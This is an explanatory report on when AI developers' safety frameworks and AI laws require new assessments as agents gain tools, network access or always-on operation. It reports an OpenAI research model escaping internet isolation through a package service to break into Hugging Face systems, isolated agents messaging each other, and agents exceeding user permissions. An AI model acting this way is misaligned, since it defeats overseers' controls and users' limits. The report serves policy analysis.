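> In our September 2026 tests, dots that had worked through ten related tasks went moderately beyond what the user had allowed in about one case in five. For example, some carried information from one task into another. During a long project, we suggest telling your dot directly whenever you change what it may do. Dots responded correctly in all 17 tests where the user's permissions changed explicitly, but 17 tests are too few to guarantee that yours always will.

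## What company safety frameworks require when a product changes

Users can't tell from a warning whether the developer ran new tests before adding a feature. A promise to run them would normally appear in the developer's safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each have one, and all four frameworks deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The hijacking of one user's email agent would cause far less harm than that, so the framework doesn't require a test for it.

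For the risks a framework covers, a product change can require the company to reassess the risk, update the safeguards, or publish something. OpenAI's framework sets a different condition for each of these duties.

| Duty | When OpenAI owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess again | A new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and no existing report on safeguards covers the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
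| Update safeguards | The system reaches High or Critical and existing safeguards are not enough | The same group, then top management |
| Publish | The deployment is "major" | The public, possibly with parts removed |

### OpenAI's triggers for a new assessment

Version 2 of the framework dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the September post announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still links to that version. OpenAI released Operator, deep research and GPT-4o's image generation under the first version. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings and stopped covering persuasion, one of the risks OpenAI had rated for Operator.

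OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that need an assessment:

- every frontier model, meaning one of its most capable models, that it plans to release
- an agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including a significant one that only employees use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features"
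- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be much more capable than expected

The clause on existing models fits most new products, but it applies only if the change also makes OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

OpenAI also presumes that a model it fine-tunes from one rated below High needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI kept o3's ratings when it moved Operator to o3 in May 2025, which is consistent with this presumption.

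OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk, and must check at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. The integration trigger suits agents well, because connecting a model to email is an integration even if the model gains no new ability.

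OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its main framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". In Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to make an update before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was made.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

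Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" and bases its assessments on how capable a model is. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update added Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and protections before a model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind also aims to detect when a model reaches such levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which allows for new tests after release.

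In October 2025, when version 3.0 of its safety framework was in force, Google said it had not assessed Gemini 2.5 Computer Use under the framework because the model's tools were limited. By the same reasoning, Google should reconsider whether an assessment is needed when it adds tools. Version 3.1 was already in force when Google announced Gemini Spark.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic now sets out its assessments in Risk Reports, and the policy has sections on their scope and timing, publication, and external review. The preview and beta of Claude in Chrome came out under earlier versions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, those versions defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not have the protections ready in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced that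 approach in February, partly to make its decisions more transparent. The policy is voluntary and is meant to address catastrophic risks, not Claude's ordinary browser mistakes.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic threat, such as an attack with a weapon. The permissions Meta added for Muse matter under those thresholds only if they make such a threat easier. Meta also promises to review the framework at least once a year, but that promise doesn't commit it to testing each product annually.

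### OpenAI's release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees, and release to the public. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). When OpenAI releases its most advanced models, it publishes the test results in a system card.

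These reviews apply to the model rather than the product. A model that already runs ChatGPT has passed its last review, so giving it a browser or launching an always-on agent built on it would not trigger another.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them. The paper's guidelines cover training, so they don't apply to a new product built on a finished model.

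Part of the November account is still relevant to products. When a model moves from research to use by employees, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. OpenAI requires a review at this step even if the model's weights haven't changed. The comparison with a public product isn't exact, because an unreleased model has had less safety testing, but OpenAI clearly accepts that new access can justify a new review.

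### Three product changes under OpenAI's rules

If OpenAI adds a browser to a model it has already released, whether it has to assess the model again depends largely on what the earlier tests allowed. OpenAI commits to testing models at their highest settings, with almost no refusals and with the best scaffolding available. If those tests included a browser at least as good as the product's, the old capability results still apply. If they didn't, and the model was rated a little below High, OpenAI should test again. Biology would be one concern, because OpenAI's biology tests examine whether a system can use tools directly, for example to order materials online.

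If a model is already rated High, adding the browser would require new capability tests only if it brought the model near Critical. In biology, a model can reach Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can do all the work of creating a biological threat without human help. A browser alone is unlikely to be enough. OpenAI would still need to know whether its safeguards can handle what the browser brings in.

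Opening network access for a coding agent can undermine the safeguards without making the model any better at hacking. OpenAI lists several arguments a developer can use to show that a model won't cause severe harm on its own. One is that the model "lacks access to output channels" and has restricted permissions. If OpenAI's report on a coding agent relies on this argument, opening the network removes part of the argument's basis, so OpenAI has to review the safeguards even if it keeps the capability rating.

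That duty is much weaker for less capable models. OpenAI says that in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If a coding agent had gained network access before then, there would have been no report on High-level cybersecurity safeguards to update. The only question under the framework would have been whether network access could plausibly raise the agent's cybersecurity capability to High.

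Turning an agent that waits for requests into one that runs all the time gives it longer to work and leaves it unsupervised more often. Extra time can raise a model's scores, as AISI's hacking tests showed, so a rating below High might need checking again. OpenAI's framework includes "Long-range autonomy" only as a research category and has no threshold for working independently over long periods. However, any model rated High or Critical needs a report on safeguards against it acting harmfully on its own.

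Astra, the model behind dots, needed such a report. Its safeguards include a monitor that can pause a task when it detects possibly unauthorized behavior. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while a task run through the API stops. User review is a weaker protection if the user is asleep, or approves the action without reading the request because dozens of others are waiting. OpenAI therefore had good reason to test the safeguards again for dots, although it could reuse Astra's capability ratings.

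### The case for testing once

If a developer has already tested a model with the best tools and no refusals, repeating the tests for each of its more restricted products would mostly produce lower scores.

New products may also give attackers little that they don't already have. Once a model is available through an API, outside developers can connect it to a browser or run it continuously before the company offers these features. If the model is safe to release through an API, the company's own browser should add little to the risk of deliberate misuse.

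Testing is also expensive. Some of the most informative studies involve laboratory work or teams of experts, and a company that had to repeat them for every feature would probably choose cheaper, shallower tests. Reviewing results for every feature could also make people as careless as users who see too many approval prompts. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. That lets it spend more time on changes that matter, as in August 2026, when it delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen security.

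Some safeguards can also apply to a model in every product. After concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever it ran the model with tools. A rule like this doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a new feature is significant, but monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers.

### The case for assessing each significant change

The point about the API applies to people who misuse a model, but not to agents that attackers hijack or that make mistakes. Someone who connects a model to a browser uses their own accounts, while a company that launches an always-on agent connects the same model to thousands or millions of other people's accounts. The model's abilities are unchanged, but it could do much more damage.

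New access can also open routes that nobody expected. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model reached the internet through an internal service for installing software packages. Agents meant to be isolated from one another had also used the service to exchange messages. This happened during research, not in a public product, but coding agents often need to install packages too. A developer that opened network access only for that purpose might consider the change minor.

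The old capability results may also now be too low. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility by promising to follow improvements in scaffolding and reassess "as needed".

OpenAI also decides for itself whether any of this requires action. Its framework doesn't define a "significant" feature or a "substantial" increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group is internal, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, although a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The people making the judgment may want to launch the product on time, but they can also be wrong without that motive. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, so the model was not being monitored, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

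The case for reassessing after each product change is stronger for safeguards than for capabilities. If an agent gains the ability to read email, its developer doesn't need to repeat a biology study but does need to check whether its filters, permissions and monitors still work, which takes much less effort. Outside reviewers could make the developer's decision more credible, but OpenAI commits to using them only when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable reviewers are available.

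### What the public learns

Even when OpenAI assesses a product again, it may not have to publish the results. For "major deployments", a term the framework doesn't define, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, the results for each area of risk, and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it also promises to disclose information about the safeguards. It may summarize or leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't promise to announce when it considers a change too small to assess.

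Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed a product privately or decided not to assess it, as the critics of GPT-5.4 Pro found.

A developer could remove much of this doubt with a short note at each launch explaining what changed, which earlier assessment the developer is relying on and why that assessment still applies. For a coding agent with new network access, the developer might report that the model's hacking score was unchanged but that the company had retested the network controls. The note would take far less work than a system card, and a developer that could not explain why the old assessment still applied would have good reason to run a new one.

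## What AI laws require for models and for products

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but the European Union and California legally require some of what those frameworks promise, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. All three tie most safety documents to the model, so a company that launches a new agent on an existing model may or may not have to give a regulator an updated report.

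Two examples help show how these laws apply. One is an always-on agent from the company that trained its model, like OpenAI's dots. The other is a browser agent that a company builds on a model it licenses from another company.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. Under the Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many applications. People use such a model through a system built on it. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and dots are a system.

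Under the Act, the "provider" of a model or system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The term "deployer" covers only organizations that use a system in their work. Perplexity is therefore the provider of Comet, and a business whose staff browse with Comet is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of a model's provider. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date, including how it tested the model and what it found, and give it to the authorities, mainly the Commission's AI Office, if they ask. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. The minimum contents of this information, listed in SpringLex's *Annex XII*, include the kinds of systems the model can go into and how it interacts with outside hardware and software. Providers that follow the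 EU's code of practice must also answer a justified request for more information within 14 days, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*.

The only document that Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of the model's training data, so it gives customers no right to see safety results. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. A company that builds on a smaller open model may therefore receive no documents.

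These rules benefit the browser company because the model's provider has to explain the model to it. The Act also counts a company that builds on its own model as a downstream provider, so the always-on agent's developer is formally in the same position, but the information only moves between teams within the same company.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

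The main duties for systems depend on their purpose. A system is high-risk if it has a use on the Act's list, which includes uses in hiring, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system robust. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses, which would include prompt injection.

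An agent's permissions do not make it high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it cannot send an email, while a general assistant that can read its user's email and spend the user's money normally isn't. The assistant's provider still has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that duty doesn't require safety tests.

### High-risk systems after the 2026 amendments

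*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the amendments postpone the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. For at least another year, a provider has to document its general-purpose model but does not yet have to produce the documents required for high-risk systems for a hiring agent built on that model.

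The amendments also changed what happens when a customer gives a general system a high-risk purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, for example, a business that turns an always-on agent into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The agent's original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the business access for testing.

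That would give the business much of the product information that customers now lack. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the business would then have to prove, without the provider's help, that an agent it didn't build is safe.

If the browser company sells its agent for a high-risk purpose, it is the provider from the start. It must have a written agreement with the model's supplier that sets out the information and technical access the company needs. The Act exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

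Advertising also affects whether a system is classified as high-risk, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material. OpenAI has described dots as "built to handle everything", and it is unclear whether such a broad slogan includes the purposes on the high-risk list. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

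### When a changed model or system counts as new

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes, as a rough rule, the provider of a new model if it trains the model further with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Giving the model a browser takes no training, so it does not make the company a provider under this rule.

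Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies a possible gap below that threshold. If a company retrains a model too lightly to become its provider, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure the modified model complies. The model's documents might then describe only the original version.

For systems, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first official assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment.

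*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes that could have this effect without altering the model's weights, including outside tools, agent scaffolding, new standing instructions and changes to filters. The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses for comparison, does not require a company to repeat tests on parts that a modification does not affect. A developer could therefore write something like an addendum instead of starting again.

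Replacing a system's underlying model could also be a substantial modification, depending on whether the provider foresaw the replacement. This gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly, so that it covers more of their later changes. A broad assessment could be good if the provider actually tests the range of models and tools it expects to use, but it could also let the provider claim that it had anticipated nearly any change.

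Schnurr gives a hospital example in which the trigger misses a change. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has modified the second system, but it may now perform worse because its maker tested it with the old scores. An agent could fail in the same way when another company updates a tool or model it relies on.

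These rules apply only to high-risk systems. A general assistant has no initial assessment to compare with, so the rules don't require its provider to reassess it when it gains access to email.

### Tools and integrations in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

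The chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but signatories recognize that they should consider the software a model may be built into and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. If they use the model in their own products, they must monitor it there. The always-on agent's developer must therefore monitor how the model behaves in the agent, but only for systemic risks.

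Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would stop holding. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes the rules for updating this report. A signatory must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the original justification. The examples include:

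- access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, or further training
- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems it is part of
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

The first two examples describe most agent launches. An always-on agent is a new system built on the model, with more tools and longer runs than a chat window. But the developer must provide an update only if these changes weaken its case that the risks are acceptable. A developer that had already tested the model with strong tools and long runs could reasonably conclude that the changes don't weaken its case. Signatories also don't have to repeat parts of an assessment that remain appropriate.

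The deadline for an update depends on how the developer classifies the launch. If a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, the developer must finish the update before release. For other triggers, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". The Code's glossary treats versions of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model, which suggests that adding a tool can be a change to the model. A developer might argue that it changed only the product. The stricter reading seems better, because the developer plans the launch and can update the documentation beforehand.

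A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing about the model's abilities or access has changed. A developer that launched an always-on agent could not easily rely on that exception, so the agent should appear in the next report even if the launch itself triggered no update.

The AI Office receives the full reports. Signatories publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

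The Code requires less for the browser agent. The agent's company does not have to write a Model Report, because it did not provide the model. The model's developer must keep a description of how the model is integrated into other systems, but only for the integrations it knows about. If it learned of a dangerous one, perhaps from an incident report or a customer, it would have to consider an update.

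### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires such a company to publish a transparency report when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside testers. A company can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

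California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), can be read two ways when applied to an agent that runs on unchanged weights.

On the broader reading, an agent with new tools is arguably a modified model, because the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" with some degree of autonomy. Launching the agent also counts as deploying the model, since the law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use.

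The narrower reading is probably right because it fits the rest of the text better, though a court could decide otherwise. When the law explains how to count computing power, it mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model, which suggests that a modification involves training. Elsewhere it refers to a model "in combination with other software", which suggests that the software is separate from the model. On this reading, a company that puts new scaffolding around a model has deployed the same model again and does not need a new report.

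SB 53 also leaves part of the question to developers. The larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, and they must then follow it. OpenAI's framework for its legal duties in California and the EU commits it to revising reports when new integrations increase the risk. California could therefore enforce that commitment against OpenAI even though SB 53 itself doesn't require such revisions, while a competitor with a narrower framework would have fewer reporting duties for a similar product.

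Even a new report might leave out the risks that matter most to an agent's users. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers theft by an unsupervised model, but only if the harm reaches that scale.

California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but it does not have to consider what "substantially modified" means. Another California law refers to modifications of an AI "system or service", according to CalMatters, but it requires documentation only of the training data.

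New York's RAISE Act now follows the California law closely. The governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments require a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, as California does. The always-on agent therefore raises the same question in both states. New York may answer it sooner, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes.

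The browser agent is easier to classify. Companies that only license a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 also excludes them, because it covers only companies that used the required computing power themselves.

If an unaffiliated company modifies a model and an incident follows, the model's developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report, according to a memo by New York's governor quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The company that modified the model may know more, but it does not have to file a report if it is not a frontier developer.

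### What each company owes for the two products

The table assumes that both agents run on frontier models with systemic risk and that neither company has retrained its model for the product.

| Law | Always-on agent from the model's developer | Browser agent on a licensed model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | Developer owes the AI Office model documentation on request | Model developer owes the AI Office the same, and owes the browser company information about the model |
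| EU AI Act, general system duties | Developer owes people notice that they are dealing with AI | Browser company owes them the same notice |
| EU AI Act, if sold for a high-risk purpose (from December 2027) | Developer owes authorities a technical file and business customers instructions for use | Browser company owes both; model developer owes it the information in their written agreement |
| Code of Practice, for signatories | Developer owes the AI Office an updated Model Report if the agent undermines the old justification | Model developer owes an update if it learns of such an effect; browser company owes none |
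| SB 53 | Developer owes the public a report on the model; probably no new one for the agent | Model developer owes the public a report on the model; browser company owes none |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

Unless the browser agent is high-risk, AI laws do not require its company to test how often attackers can hijack the agent, even though that company is best placed to do so.

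The always-on agent may require an updated report, but that report goes to a regulator and concerns large-scale risks. OpenAI probably told the public more in its appendix on dots than SB 53 required for that launch. A developer could publish nothing about a similar agent and still comply with the law.

### Disagreement over whether the laws fit agents

Schnurr argues that the EU's rules on changes of purpose fit agents poorly. The rules assume that somebody decides to use a system for a high-risk purpose, but an agent may take on such a purpose by itself. For example, an assistant told to tidy a recruitment inbox might start ranking the applicants. The employer never chose to use it for hiring decisions, and the developer never sold it for that, so it is unclear who should have assessed it.

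A stricter rule would also have drawbacks. If any use of an assistant in connection with a hiring decision made the assistant high-risk, an employer whose staff used it to summarize résumés could become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that this would burden many ordinary users of general tools and undermine the Act's attempt to match duties to risks. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a higher threshold, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

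The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were more satisfied with the model-based approach. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies and wanted its duties to stay limited to the most advanced models. They also thought that the AI Office needed far more staff and that some legal gaps remained. They were discussing severe risks in general, not agents in particular.

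These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different harms. The Code's rules on tools and integrations suit dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, but do little for a person whose agent forwards private email to a stranger. To cover that harm, a law would have to apply based on what an agent can access, regardless of its purpose or the size of its model.

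### Misleading claims about a product

Consumer protection law already applies to products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

Evidence about a model can support a claim about an agent only if it also holds for the agent. Mistral, for example, promises that its agent does nothing important in a connected tool without the user's approval. To support a promise like this, a company would need to test the finished product, including its approval prompts, because a model's refusal rate doesn't measure whether the agent waits for approval.

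The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Prompt injection could qualify, because a user can't avoid an instruction hidden in a page. A general warning that users are responsible for whatever their agent does might not protect a company that ignored a known, fixable weakness.

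In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). These are investigations, not findings that either company misled anyone.

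The inquiry could show the government internal safety evidence that no AI law requires companies to publish. But consumer protection law works mostly after the fact and does not require a safety report at launch. It could even discourage one, because an exact failure rate gives investigators more to check than a vague reassurance does. SB 53 similarly bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which somewhat lowers the risk of publishing.

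Of the major AI bills before Congress in early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to products. This discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That might cover an agent that sends a stranger's home address to an attacker. But liability for the browser agent could fall on the company that trained the model, even though another company decided what the agent could read and send.
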